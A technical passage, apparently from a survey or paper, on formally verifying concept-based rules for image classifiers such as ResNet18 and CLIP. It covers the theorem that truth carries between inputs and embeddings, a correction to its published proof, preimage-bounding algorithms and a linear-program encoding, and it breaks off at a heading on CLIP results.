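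Con_spec also cannot describe where things are. Its representation map assigns one number per concept to the whole image, so it cannot express "the wheels are below the cab" or "every wheel touches the road". *NeuroStrata* (2025) handles such statements by extracting a graph of the objects in a video and their relations, then checking the graph against formulas with "there exists" and "eventually". Con_spec can imitate "for every concept" with a long conjunction, as hasCon does, but it has no list of objects to quantify over.

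The logic also cannot express that one formula is true because another is. Whether an implication is true at an input depends only on whether its two halves are true there, not on any influence between them.

### Neural network logic

Bollig's lecture notes define a language with the quantifiers that Con_spec lacks. Neural network logic, or NNL, has variables that range over real numbers, so an image needs one variable for each pixel value. Its grammar is

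t ::= a·x | b | t + t

φ ::= t ≤ t | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ∃x. φ | N(x₁, …, xₘ) = (y₁, …, yₙ),

where a and b are rational constants and N is a neural network. The last form is true when N turns the x values into the y values. "For all" (∀) abbreviates "there is no counterexample".

The toy network passes a and b straight into its embedding, so the truck rule becomes

∀a, b, c, s, t. (N(a, b, c) = (s, t) ∧ s > t) ⇒ a > b,

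with s and t for the truck and cat scores. NNL can also express a fact about the toy network that is out of Con_spec's reach, that the third input number never matters:

∀a, b, c, c′, s, t. N(a, b, c) = (s, t) ⇒ N(a, b, c′) = (s, t).

Bollig expresses fairness in much the same way, as the requirement that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features get the same decision. Other NNL formulas compare two networks, for instance to show that a small one can safely replace a large one.

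NNL can express many Con_spec rules even though it has no concept names. Under the aligned map, a strength predicate is a linear inequality on the embedding. A user can treat the encoder and the head as two networks, put variables for the embedding between them, and write the inequality over those variables after rounding its coefficients to rational numbers. The formula doesn't record that the inequality represents a concept such as wheels, so the user has to note that separately.

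For ReLU networks, an algorithm can decide every NNL sentence. Bollig's proof replaces each neuron with a linear formula stating that its output is 0 if the weighted sum z is at most 0, and z otherwise. The result is a sentence of linear real arithmetic, which was already known to be decidable. Deciding formulas that use only "there exists" is NP-complete, so no known method solves all of them efficiently. Searching for a counterexample to a Con_spec rule means deciding such a formula when the encoder is a ReLU network and linear inequalities define the scope.

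VNN-LIB 2.0, the standard query format, is between the two languages in expressiveness. A query is a search for an input that satisfies a list of quantifier-free conditions. Roy and colleagues let a query declare two copies of one network, which is enough to search for a pair of images that violates global robustness. But a query cannot put "there exists" inside "for all". That nesting is needed to state that every possible pair of scores comes from some input, which NNL can express as ∀s, t. ∃a, b, c. N(a, b, c) = (s, t).

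## Why truth carries between inputs and embeddings

Checking a Con_spec rule over a set of photographs seems to require reasoning about the whole network, from the pixels up. For ResNet18 that would be a very large calculation. The first layer alone produces 802,816 numbers for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and a solver would need a variable for each of them. Mangal and colleagues prove that the solver can leave the encoder out and work only with embeddings and the head. Their Theorem 1 applies to a classifier f with encoder f_enc and head f_head, any formula e and any scope B:

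(f, rep, B) ⊨ e if and only if (f_head, rep_Z, f_enc(B)) ⊨ e.

The left side is about the inputs in B, and the right side is about the set of their embeddings, f_enc(B). On the right, rep_Z is a version of the representation map that takes embeddings instead of inputs, and the head is treated as a classifier by itself. ResNet18's head is a single linear layer, so the right side is far easier to check, provided we can describe f_enc(B).

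### The premise

The theorem rests on one condition. For every concept con and every input x,

rep(con)(x) = rep_Z(con)(f_enc(x)).

The condition is that a concept's strength depends on the input only through the input's embedding, or in mathematical terms, that rep factors through the encoder. The aligned map meets this condition by construction, since its strengths are cos(M f_enc(x) + d, q_con). Replacing f_enc(x) with z gives rep_Z(con)(z) = cos(Mz + d, q_con). In the toy network, rep_Z(wheels)(z) is the cosine between z and (1, 0).

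The condition holds exactly when each concept has the same strength at every input in a fibre. If rep factors through the encoder, two inputs with the same embedding must get the same strength. Conversely, if strengths never vary within a fibre, we can define rep_Z(con)(z) as the strength shared by all inputs over z.

The theorem only requires each atomic statement to have one truth value per fibre. The strengths themselves can vary along a fibre, because formulas only compare them. Suppose the toy network's map multiplied every cosine by 1 + c². Between the inputs (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5), the strength of wheels would rise from 0.89 to about 23 and that of ears from 0.45 to about 12, but wheels > ears would be true at both.

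Many statements besides comparisons pass this test. A threshold on one cosine passes if the network computes the cosine from the embedding, and so does a half-space probe. Statements still pass if we subtract a dataset's average embedding, because the average is a fixed vector. "The network still predicts truck after we erase ears from the embedding" also passes, and Canizales and colleagues build their explanations from statements of this kind. The proof below would cover all of these if they were added as atoms.

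### The proof for a single input

The core of the argument is Lemma 1, which states that a formula e is true at an input x, for f and rep, exactly when it is true at the embedding f_enc(x), for f_head and rep_Z. Mangal and colleagues state the lemma for inputs in B, but the proof doesn't use this restriction, so the lemma holds for every input.

The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. The base cases are the two kinds of atom, and the inductive step shows that each connective preserves the result.

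- **Strength predicates.** The formula con1 > con2 is true at x when rep(con1)(x) > rep(con2)(x). By the premise, these two numbers equal rep_Z(con1)(f_enc(x)) and rep_Z(con2)(f_enc(x)), so the same inequality decides the formula at the embedding.
- **Predictions.** The formula predict(c) is true at x when c alone has the highest score in f(x). Since f(x) = f_head(f_enc(x)), the head produces the same scores from the embedding, with the same top classes. This step uses the split into encoder and head and needs nothing from rep.
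- **Negation.** Suppose the lemma holds for e. Then ¬e is true at x when e is false at x, which happens exactly when e is false at f_enc(x), and so exactly when ¬e is true there.
- **Conjunction.** Suppose the lemma holds for e₁ and e₂. Then e₁ ∧ e₂ is true at x when both parts are true at x, which happens exactly when both are true at f_enc(x).
- **Disjunction.** The argument is the same, with "at least one part" in place of "both parts".

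For the connectives, the proof uses only truth-functionality, the principle that the truth value of a compound formula depends only on the truth values of its parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory*, an article on a general theory of logical systems, describes this kind of induction as the common way to prove such results and says that the quantifier step is usually the difficult one. The proof for Con_spec is short because Con_spec has no quantifiers.

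For example, the rule predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears failed at the input (1, 1.2, 0). It must also fail at (1, 1.2, 7), because both inputs have the embedding (1, 1.2) and the calculation uses only the embedding.

The step for predictions requires the embedding to contain everything the head receives. ResNet18 is built from blocks with skip connections, which carry a copy of the signal around two layers and add it back afterwards. If an analyst cut the network inside a block and kept only the main path, part of the signal would bypass the embedding, and the scores would no longer be a function of the embedding alone. Cutting between blocks avoids this.

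The prediction must also be a function of the scores. When Mangal and colleagues use CLIP as a classifier, they break ties at random, so two inputs in the same fibre could receive different classes. The formal truth clause avoids this because a tie makes predict(c) false for every class.

Lemma 2 starts from an embedding instead. For any z in f_enc(B) and any input x in the fibre over z, the formula has the same truth value at z and at x. Mangal and colleagues prove this by a separate induction, but it is Lemma 1 applied to an input whose embedding is z. Lemma 2 does make explicit that x can be any member of the fibre, including one outside B.

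### The same result in terms of sets

Let X be the input space and Z the embedding space. Write T_X(e) for the set of inputs where e is true and T_Z(e) for the set of embeddings where e is true. Lemma 1 then becomes a single equation:

T_X(e) = f_enc⁻¹(T_Z(e)).

The inputs where a formula is true are the preimage of the embeddings where it is true. In the toy network, wheels > ears is true on the half-plane of embeddings (a, b) with a > b. Its preimage is the set of all input triples (a, b, c) with a > b, whatever the value of c. For ResNet18 with the aligned map, wheels > ears is true on a half-space of the 512-dimensional embedding space. The preimage of this half-space is a set of images that probably has no usable description in pixels, but the equation still lets us reason about it.

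The induction works because preimages preserve the three operations that correspond to "not", "and" and "or". For any sets S and S′ of embeddings,

f_enc⁻¹(Z \ S) = X \ f_enc⁻¹(S),

f_enc⁻¹(S ∩ S′) = f_enc⁻¹(S) ∩ f_enc⁻¹(S′),

f_enc⁻¹(S ∪ S′) = f_enc⁻¹(S) ∪ f_enc⁻¹(S′),

where Z \ S is the complement of S, the set of embeddings outside it. All three follow from the fact that an input x has only one embedding. For the intersection, x is in the left-hand set when f_enc(x) is in both S and S′, and that is also when x is in both preimages. A map between families of sets that preserves these operations is called a Boolean homomorphism.

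Negation shows how this replaces a step of the induction. If T_X(e) is the preimage of T_Z(e), then

T_X(¬e) = X \ f_enc⁻¹(T_Z(e)) = f_enc⁻¹(Z \ T_Z(e)) = f_enc⁻¹(T_Z(¬e)).

Preimages also preserve unions and intersections of infinitely many sets, so the result would still hold if Con_spec allowed infinitely long conjunctions. A connective that doesn't combine truth sets in these ways would need a separate argument.

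### Why images behave worse

We might try to go the other way and map the inputs where a statement is true forward to their image. For arbitrary sets of inputs, this goes wrong. Let A = {(2, 1, 0)} and A′ = {(2, 1, 5)}, two sets with one input each, both over the embedding (2, 1). The toy encoder reaches every point of the plane, which gives these results:

| Operation | Operation first, then image | Images first, then operation |
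|---|---|---|
| A ∩ A′ | empty set | {(2, 1)} |
| Complement of A | whole plane | plane without (2, 1) |
| A ∪ A′ | {(2, 1)} | {(2, 1)} |

A and A′ have no inputs in common, but their images are identical. The complement of A contains (2, 1, 5), so its image contains (2, 1). Only union gives the same result whether it is applied before or after taking images. An embedding belongs to the image of a set if at least one input that maps to it is in the set, and for A and A′ those inputs are different.

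A logic that defined truth on embeddings through images would therefore contain contradictions. Suppose the third number in the toy network's input, c, measures how wet the road is, and the road counts as wet when c > 3. Every embedding comes from some inputs with c > 3 and others with c ≤ 3. The image of the wet inputs is therefore the whole plane, and so is the image of the dry ones, so both "wet" and "not wet" would be true at every embedding.

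This problem does not arise when a set A consists of whole fibres, meaning that it contains either all or none of the inputs in each fibre. The images of A and its complement then share no embedding, and the image of A ∩ A′ is the intersection of the images of A and A′, for any A′. By Lemma 2, the set of inputs where a Con_spec formula is true consists of whole fibres. Because the set of inputs where the road is wet does not consist of whole fibres, no Con_spec formula can define it when all concept strengths come from the toy embedding.

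### From single inputs to scopes

Theorem 1 needs one more fact, which relates images to preimages. For any scope B and any set S of embeddings,

f_enc(B) ⊆ S if and only if B ⊆ f_enc⁻¹(S).

For any set S of embeddings, B ⊆ f_enc⁻¹(S) exactly when f_enc(B) ⊆ S, because both conditions mean that f_enc(x) is in S for every x in B. The theorem follows from this equivalence and Lemma 1. By definition, (f, rep, B) ⊨ e means that B ⊆ T_X(e). By Lemma 1, T_X(e) = f_enc⁻¹(T_Z(e)). The equivalence then gives f_enc(B) ⊆ T_Z(e) as the same condition, which is the definition of (f_head, rep_Z, f_enc(B)) ⊨ e.

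In the toy network, let B contain all inputs with a between 2 and 3, b between 0 and 1, and c between −100 and 100. The network maps B onto the rectangle of embeddings with a between 2 and 3 and b between 0 and 1. Since a is at least 2 and b is at most 1, wheels > ears is true throughout the rectangle, and by the theorem it is also true throughout B. Checking embeddings instead of inputs reduces the number of variables from three to two in this example, and from 150,528 to 512 for a photograph given to ResNet18.

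Counterexamples also transfer. If a formula is false at some embedding in f_enc(B), then at least one input in B has that embedding, and the formula is false at that input. The theorem guarantees that this input exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Finding it requires inverting the encoder, which researchers can usually do only approximately, using the kind of iterative search that produces model metamers.

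An embedding outside f_enc(B) is no evidence about B, and some embeddings do not come from any image. ResNet18's 512 numbers are averages of ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so a rule that fails only at embeddings with a negative coordinate is true of every image. This matters because solvers work with simple regions, such as boxes, that can be larger than f_enc(B).

The theorem covers truth at every member of a set. It does not carry over unchanged to proportions, such as the satisfaction probabilities that Hu and colleagues measure. Consider the rule predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears on the three toy inputs (2, 1, 0), (2, 1, 5) and (1, 1.2, 0). The rule is true at the first two, so it holds for two thirds of the inputs. But these inputs produce only two distinct embeddings, (2, 1) and (1, 1.2), and the rule is true only at the first, so it holds for half of the embeddings. To get the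 right proportion from embeddings, an analyst has to count each embedding once for every input that produced it. Lemma 1 guarantees that this count is correct.

### The last step of the published proof

Mangal and colleagues prove the theorem one direction at a time, and the direction from embeddings to inputs relies on an equation that is false in general. They assume that e is true at every embedding in f_enc(B). By Lemma 2, e is then true at every input whose embedding lies in f_enc(B). To conclude that e is true throughout B, they assert that

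{v | v′ ∈ f_enc(B) and v ∈ f_enc⁻¹(v′)} = B.

The set on the left is the preimage of the image of B. It can be much larger than B, as it is when B contains only (2, 1, 0). The two sides are equal only when B consists of whole fibres. They would be equal for every B if the encoder were one-to-one, but ResNet18's encoder is not.

Replacing the equals sign with ⊇ corrects the mistake, and the theorem holds as stated. The proof requires only that the set on the left contain every input in B, which it does because every input belongs to the fibre over its own embedding.

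The corrected step also proves a stronger result than the theorem. A formula is true throughout B if and only if it is true throughout the preimage of f_enc(B). So a developer who checks a rule on 5,000 test photographs has also checked it on every other input that shares an embedding with one of them. The published equation wrongly implies that there are no such other inputs.

They also limit what a developer can achieve by choosing the scope B carefully. Mangal and colleagues would like B to contain only realistic inputs, since most points of the input space are meaningless noise. But excluding a patch of noise from B does not make the requirement any easier to meet if the patch shares an embedding with a realistic photograph, because a rule that fails on the patch also fails on the photograph. Restricting the scope to realistic images therefore helps only with fibres that contain no realistic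 image.

### Truth under a change of notation

Lemma 1 is an instance of a pattern that logicians and computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. Goguen and Burstall wrote *Institutions* (1992) in response to what they called a "population explosion" of logics in computer science. They wanted to prove results for all these logics at once, so they defined an abstract logical system, which they named an institution. An institution has a collection of vocabularies. Each vocabulary comes with sentences, models (here, the things that make sentences true or false), and a relation that determines which models satisfy which sentences.

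A change of vocabulary φ translates sentences forwards, from the old vocabulary to the new one, and converts models backwards, from new to old. The two must fit together. For every old sentence e and every new model m′,

m′ ⊨ φ(e) if and only if φ(m′) ⊨ e.

This is the satisfaction condition. Goguen and Burstall sum it up as "Truth is invariant under change of notation."

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the definitions with propositional logic. Suppose the old vocabulary contains p and q, the new one contains only r, and φ maps both p and q to r. The sentence ¬p ∧ q then becomes ¬r ∧ r. A model of the new vocabulary gives r a truth value, and converting the model backwards gives p and q that same value. The translated sentence is a contradiction, so it is false in every new model. The original is also false in the converted model, because it is true only when p is false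 and q is true.

For Con_spec, the inputs are the new models, the embeddings are the old ones, and the encoder maps inputs to embeddings. The formula stays the same string of symbols, with rep in place of rep_Z. The satisfaction condition then becomes "e is true at x if and only if e is true at f_enc(x)", which is Lemma 1. Goguen and Burstall also state the condition compactly using preimages, which for a single formula gives T_X(e) = f_enc⁻¹(T_Z(e)). *The Institutional Approach*, a 2018 treatment of the same theory, calls the pair of maps in opposite directions an infomorphism, a term from the theory of classifications.

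In a network with many layers, a statement about a late layer can always be restated as a statement about an earlier one, or about the pixels, by first applying the layers in between. A statement about an earlier layer can be restated as one about a later layer only if its truth value is constant on each fibre, the set of points that the layers in between map to the same embedding.

Some critics of institution theory thought it was enough to require half of the satisfaction condition, that a sentence true in the new model is also true in the converted one. In a language with negation, this half implies the other. Suppose every formula true at an input were also true at its embedding, but some formula e were true at an embedding and false at an input that maps to it. Then ¬e would be true at the input and therefore at the embedding, which contradicts e being true there.

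Goguen and Burstall wanted such translations partly so that a theorem prover built for one logic could prove theorems in another, and one of their main results gives conditions under which this is safe. Mangal and colleagues similarly use a solver for linear constraints on embeddings to establish facts about photographs.

### Predicates that depend on more than the embedding

The premise can fail, and the simplest case comes from Con_spec itself. If CLIP's own image encoder g_img supplies the concept strengths while ResNet18 supplies the predictions, CLIP may assign different strengths to two images that ResNet18 maps to the same embedding, in which case rep_Z does not exist. The appendix of Mangal and colleagues' paper cites this CLIP-only map when it introduces the premise. This appears to be a slip, since the theorem in the main text names only maps that take the classifier's embedding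 as input.

The same map causes no problem when CLIP is also the classifier. Mangal and colleagues state a second theorem for this case, in which g_img is the encoder and the head is a comparison with class captions. Whether a predicate satisfies the premise therefore depends on the encoder it is paired with.

We could try to handle the mixed case by joining the two encoders into one that sends x to the pair (f_enc(x), g_img(x)). Both predictions and strengths are functions of the pair, so Theorem 1 applies again. The difficulty is now in describing the image of the scope, which consists of the pairs that actually occur together. This description depends on how the two encoders vary together over B, so a solver has to reason about both in full.

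If we ignored the connection and allowed every combination of a ResNet18 embedding with a CLIP embedding, the test would be safe but nearly useless. The rule predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears would hold over all combinations only if ResNet18 never predicted truck on B, or if wheels were stronger than ears in the CLIP embeddings on all of B. On a scope with both trucks and cats, a good classifier would normally fail this test even if it satisfied the rule on every image.

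The alignment map avoids all this because it needs only the classifier's embedding. If the alignment were faithful, the CLIP-only strengths would also satisfy the premise. If the map matched CLIP only on B, Theorem 1 would hold for B with those strengths, but it might not extend to the rest of each fibre. With the aligned strengths, the theorem holds however inaccurate the map is. Even random numbers in M would satisfy it, although wheels > ears would then be unrelated to actual wheels.

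Specification networks raise the same difficulty, since they read the pixels and their output can differ within a fibre. Xie and colleagues therefore do not use this kind of shortcut. They introduce a variable for every neuron in both networks and a formula that ties each hidden or output neuron to the layer before it. They prove by induction over the layers that these formulas reproduce the networks' calculations. For handwritten digits, the classifier has 30 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and the detector has 30 hidden neurons and 2 outputs, which makes 72 formulas over 784 shared pixel values. The approach is general, but ResNet18's first layer alone would need more than 800,000 formulas.

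Reading a concept from a layer before the cut, as Dankworth and Schwalbe would like to do for simple concepts, can break the premise as well. Two images can differ at an early layer but have the same later embedding, so a probe for "octagonal" on the early layer may give different outputs for them. Moving the cut back to the earliest layer that any predicate in the formula uses fixes this. Concepts from later layers remain available, because the network computes those layers from the earlier one. But the head then includes all the layers in between, with their nonlinear operations, which removes much of the saving.

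### Different images, same verdict

Even when the theorem's premise holds, a predicate computed from embeddings cannot distinguish two images that share an embedding. If a photograph of a truck has the same embedding as an image without wheels, any threshold predicate for wheels must be wrong about one of them. Better captions or a better alignment map cannot fix this, because the encoder has already discarded the difference.

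*Unaligning Everything* (2024) studies how to find such images efficiently for vision transformers, by searching for inputs whose embedding matches that of a chosen target, such as a picture of a strawberry. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) studies a looser match, in which the images need only preserve the response of a single output unit. In a vision transformer, images made by varying the pixels were much harder to interpret than those made by varying middle or late layers. One number is far easier to preserve than 512, so these results exaggerate the variety to expect within a fibre. They are more relevant to a single strength predicate, which depends on only one direction in the embedding space.

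Theorem 1 holds for useless encoders as well as good ones. If f_enc gave every image the same embedding, there would be a single fibre, and every formula would be true of all images or of none. Verification would be trivial, since there would be only one embedding to check.

Moving the cut changes which images the logic can distinguish. Two images that agree at one layer agree at every later layer, so fibres never shrink as the cut moves towards the output. With the cut at the pixels, each fibre contains one image and no information is lost, but the head is the entire network, so the theorem saves no work. Checking predictions is trivial with the cut at the class scores, because the head does nothing, but concept strengths must then be computed from ten numbers. Any two photographs with the same ten scores would have the same strengths for wheels, ears and every other concept in the vocabulary.

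## Proving formulas over regions of embedding space

By Theorem 1, a formula holds over a scope B exactly when it is true at every embedding in f_enc(B). If B is a finite set of photographs, a developer can compute the embeddings and check them one by one. For larger scopes, nobody knows which embeddings f_enc(B) contains. Developers want the scope to contain every realistic photograph, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise mathematical definition. Even a scope with a simple definition, such as a box of pixel values, becomes a complicated set of embeddings after ResNet18's layers transform it.

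Mangal and colleagues therefore replace f_enc(B) with a region, a set of embeddings that is easy to describe. Each region is a box, defined by a lower and an upper limit on each of the 512 coordinates.

### Proofs and spurious counterexamples

Suppose a region R contains f_enc(B), and a solver proves that a formula holds at every embedding in R. The formula then holds for every input in the preimage of R. This preimage contains B and usually many other inputs, so the proof covers more than the developer asked for.

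Counterexamples are less reliable, because an embedding in R where the formula fails may come from an input in B, from an input outside B, or from no input at all. A counterexample is spurious if no input in B produces it.

In the toy network, let B contain (1, 0.2, 0) and (3, 2.4, 0). Both satisfy the rule predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears, since the network predicts truck and the first coordinate is larger than the second. The smallest box around their embeddings has a between 1 and 3 and b between 0.2 and 2.4. It also contains (1, 1.4), where truck scores 1.5 and cat scores 1.4, so the network still predicts truck, but ears is stronger than wheels. The rule fails at this point and on about 13% of the box's area.

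The toy encoder can output every point of the plane, so some inputs, such as (1, 1.4, 0), have the embedding (1, 1.4), but none of them is in B. If the encoder produced only embeddings on the straight line through (1, 0.2) and (3, 2.4), no input would have the embedding (1, 1.4), but the box would still contain it.

A box doesn't capture how coordinates vary together. In B, strong ears come with strong wheels, but the box also contains points with strong ears and weak wheels. The problem gets much worse in higher dimensions. A box with 512 coordinates has 2⁵¹² corners, about 10¹⁵⁴, and each corner is a different combination of extreme values.

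The convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest convex set that contains them, is a tighter region than the box. In the example it is the line segment between the two points, and the rule holds on all of it. Under the aligned map a strength predicate is a half-space, which is convex, so for any number of images, if wheels > ears is true at every embedding, it is true throughout their convex hull. Proving this requires no solver. For these rules, a box is a harder test than the hull only because it also contains combinations of coordinate values that lie outside the hull.

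### Negation reverses an approximation

An over-approximation of a set contains the whole set, and an under-approximation lies inside it. To ensure that no false formula passes the test, we can over-approximate the scope, as above, or under-approximate the set where the formula is true. With either approximation, a true formula may still fail.

Negation swaps the inner and outer bounds. If U ⊆ S ⊆ O, then the complement of S contains the complement of O and lies inside the complement of U. Suppose that in the toy network an analyst can be certain of wheels > ears only where a > b + 0.2, and can rule it out only where a ≤ b − 0.2. The negation is then certain only where a ≤ b − 0.2. An analyst who negated the first condition instead would wrongly conclude that wheels is not stronger wherever a ≤ b + 0.2, but wheels is stronger at (1, 0.9).

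"And" and "or" preserve the direction of approximation. The truck rule is short for ¬predict(truck) ∨ wheels > ears, so under-approximating the set where it is true requires an over-approximation for predict(truck), which is negated, and an under-approximation for wheels > ears.

The search for counterexamples uses the same swap. A verifier over-approximates the set where the rule fails and tries to show that this larger set is empty. An empty under-approximation would not prove the rule, because it could leave out counterexamples.

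### Algorithms that bound preimages

A proof over a region covers every image in the region's preimage, so we would like to know which images those are. Computing the preimage exactly is infeasible for large networks. A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of its input space, and *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the exact method has to visit these pieces, whose number grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Researchers therefore compute sets that either lie inside the preimage or contain it.

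*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVPROP, an algorithm that over-approximates the preimage of a set of outputs, meaning all the inputs that lead to those outputs. The output set is defined by linear inequalities. INVPROP picks a direction c in the input space and looks for the smallest value of c · x among the inputs x in the preimage. The whole preimage then lies in the half-space where c · x is at least that value. Intersecting the half-spaces for several directions gives the over-approximation. The algorithm doesn't need the exact minimum, because any lower bound on it also gives a valid half-space.

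INVPROP gets such bounds quickly by replacing each ReLU with linear inequalities and working on the dual of the resulting problem, where any permitted values of the variables give a valid lower bound. It also uses the constraint on the outputs to narrow the possible values in earlier layers, and repeats this until the bounds stop improving. On a control problem with two state variables, Kotha and colleagues obtained over-approximations more than 2,500 times tighter than those from earlier work, in less than half the time. INVPROP is now part of the verifier α,β-CROWN.

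PREMAP bounds the preimage from both sides. Suppose the target outputs are those with g(x) ≥ 0, and linear functions g_low and g_up satisfy g_low(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ g_up(x) for every x in some box of inputs. Then for these inputs

g_low(x) ≥ 0 ⇒ g(x) ≥ 0 ⇒ g_up(x) ≥ 0.

The first condition defines an under-approximation of the preimage and the last an over-approximation. Both are polytopes, shapes with flat sides.

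A single neuron that outputs ReLU(z) for z between −1 and 1 illustrates the method. Its output is at least 0.4 exactly when z is at least 0.4. On this interval, the line (z + 1)/2 lies on or above the ReLU and reaches 0.4 at z = −0.2, so the over-approximation runs from −0.2 to 1. The line 0.5z lies on or below the ReLU and reaches 0.4 at z = 0.8, so the under-approximation runs from 0.8 to 1. Splitting the interval at 0 removes the error, because the output is always 0 on the left and exactly z on the right. Both approximations then run from 0.4 to 1. PREMAP repeats such splits across a network, choosing the parts where the approximation is worst, and returns a union of non-overlapping polytopes.

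Whether to use an under-approximation or an over-approximation depends on the question. Zhang and colleagues use under-approximations to prove that at least a given proportion of a region leads to some output. An over-approximation cannot prove this because it may include inputs outside the preimage. Using both makes it possible to certify a property and its negation. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) does this for a small network that separates normal inputs from outliers. The network is guaranteed to classify points inside the under-approximation of the normal set as normal and points outside the over-approximation as outliers. Points between the two remain undecided.

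Björklund and colleagues also extended PREMAP to convolutional networks, which include ResNet18. They tested it on 32-by-32-pixel photographs of traffic signs in which only a patch of between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels could vary, so at most 108 input numbers could change. For a network with three convolutional layers, the new version covered at least 90% of the estimated preimage within ten minutes in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for the original. A full ResNet18 photograph has 150,528 input numbers that can vary, and ResNet18's first layer is about 28 times as large as the test network's. Describing the images that map into a Con_spec region is therefore well beyond what these methods have handled.

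*Out of the Shadows* (2025) reduces the number of splits by repeatedly using the set of unsafe outputs to shrink an enclosure of the unsafe inputs. Another option is to give up certainty. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, draw n random points from a candidate box and keep the box only if all of them have the required property. If less than a fraction R of the box had the property, the chance of this would be below Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ equal to an acceptable error probability δ gives

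n = ln δ / ln R.

For R = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this requires 459 points regardless of the number of dimensions, so the test would take little compute even in a 512-dimensional embedding space. But it allows up to 1% of the box to violate the rule. Because that 1% is measured by volume rather than by how often photographs occur there, it could contain all the realistic embeddings.

Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, change the predictor instead. Their model has several components, each increasing with a form of distance from a learned centre, and outputs the smallest component value. The inputs with output at most g are then exactly a union of ellipsoids. The model has to be built this way from the start, so the method doesn't help with an already trained ResNet18. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) also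 intervenes during training, using approximate preimages to guide it.

### The embedding gap

The proofs by Mangal and colleagues cover the images whose embeddings are in the box, but the researchers do not compute this set of images, called the box's preimage. A developer cannot tell from the box's 1,024 limits what those images show.

This is a case of the embedding gap between meaningful terms and raw vectors. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) considers a conventional program that contains a neural network and divides the proof that the whole system is safe into three lemmas. One shows that the system is safe if the network meets a requirement stated in meaningful units. Another shows that the network meets a corresponding requirement on its raw input and output vectors. The third connects the two requirements, and the paper defines the embedding gap as the lack of a practical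 way to prove it.

Their example is a car on a road 6 metres wide, with a crosswind and a noisy position sensor. A network steers the car using its current sensor reading x and its previous one y. Using Agda, a program for writing and checking proofs, Daggitt and colleagues prove that the car stays on the road if the wind never shifts by more than 1 per time step, the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres, and the controller satisfies

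|controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

whenever x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25 metres. The network doesn't receive metres, though. A normalisation step first turns x into (x + 4)/8, so 3.25 metres becomes about 0.906. Vehicle, their specification language, lets the user write the requirement in metres and include the normalisation. Its compiler then produces the query about raw vectors for an automatic verifier and exports the verified result to Agda.

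The gap in the car example can be closed because one line of arithmetic relates metres to network inputs. Con_spec has to link what a photograph shows to the 512 numbers in its embedding. Theorem 1 covers the step between pixels and embeddings, but nobody has a formula relating pixels to actual wheels, so a compiler has nothing to translate. The representation map stands in for that formula, and Mangal and colleagues state that their verification is sound only relative to the map.

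### The linear program

To check predict(c) ⇒ con1 > con2 over a box, the solver looks for an embedding where predict(c) is true and con1 > con2 is false. Let w be the unknown embedding and z the vector that the alignment map produces from it. The head has a weight vector A_k and a constant b_k for each class k, and q₁ and q₂ are the concept vectors. The conditions on w and z are

- lᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each of the 512 coordinates,
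- (A_c − A_k) · w + b_c − b_k ≥ 0 for each of the nine other classes k,
- z = Mw + d,
- cos(z, q₂) > cos(z, q₁).

The first three are linear. In the fourth, the length of z cancels as before, leaving

z · q₂/‖q₂‖ > z · q₁/‖q₁‖,

which is linear in z. If no w meets all the conditions, Mangal and colleagues count the rule as proved over the box.

They also want to know how badly a rule can fail, so they add a slack variable ε to the last condition,

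z · q₂/‖q₂‖ > ε + z · q₁/‖q₁‖,

and ask for the largest possible ε. The result is a linear program, a type of problem that solvers handle efficiently even with thousands of variables. In the toy box, the program maximises b − a subject to b ≤ a + 0.5. The answer is 0.5, which it reaches along the line from (1, 1.5) to (1.9, 2.4).

The encoding depends on the head being a single linear layer. A head with ReLU layers would need a more powerful solver. The difficulty of the check also depends on the direction of the rule. A counterexample to wheels > ears ⇒ predict(truck) is an embedding where some other class scores at least as high as truck. Any of the nine other classes could do so, so the check takes nine linear programs or one program with integer variables.

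The solver counts a tie for the top score as satisfying predict(c), which can only add counterexamples to these rules. In the toy box, truck and cat tie at every point that reaches 0.5, but embeddings just inside the line violate the rule by almost as much.

The encoding treats ties between concepts the opposite way and can miss a counterexample. When wheels and ears are equally strong, wheels > ears is false, but the solver's strict inequality excludes the embedding. Take the toy box with a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1. At its corner (1, 1), the network predicts truck and the two concepts tie, so the rule fails. The rule holds everywhere else in the box, so the solver would find no counterexample. A negative maximum for ε proves the rule, but a maximum of exactly 0 shows only that con2 is never stronger than con1 where the network predicts c. Very small margins are also doubtful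 because, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, verification may treat a network as a function on real numbers, whereas the running network rounds its calculations.

The slack also has no fixed scale. Removing the length of z from the inequality means that ε measures

‖z‖ · (cos(z, q₂) − cos(z, q₁)),

which is the cosine difference multiplied by the length of the vector. The toy embeddings (1, 1.4) and (10, 10.4) both give ε = 0.4, but their cosine differences are about 0.23 and 0.03. The program therefore favours long vectors, and a larger ε in one box than in another doesn't always indicate a larger difference in concept strength.

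### The RIVAL10 set-up

Mangal and colleagues test the method on RIVAL10, whose annotators labelled each photograph for 18 attributes, and use these attributes as the concepts. For each class, they pair every relevant concept with every irrelevant one and expect the relevant one to be stronger. Trucks have six relevant concepts and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 strength predicates, such as wheels > wings and metallic > tail. The ten classes have 522 predicates in total.

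The classifier under test is a ResNet18 with 96.73% accuracy on the test images. The researchers also verify CLIP itself as a classifier, with 98.79% accuracy. They try to prove only the predicates that hold on more than 95% of the training images, since the others are less likely to be meaningful. The problems have no integer variables, and the SCIP solver took no more than a few seconds on each specification.

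### Results for CLIP

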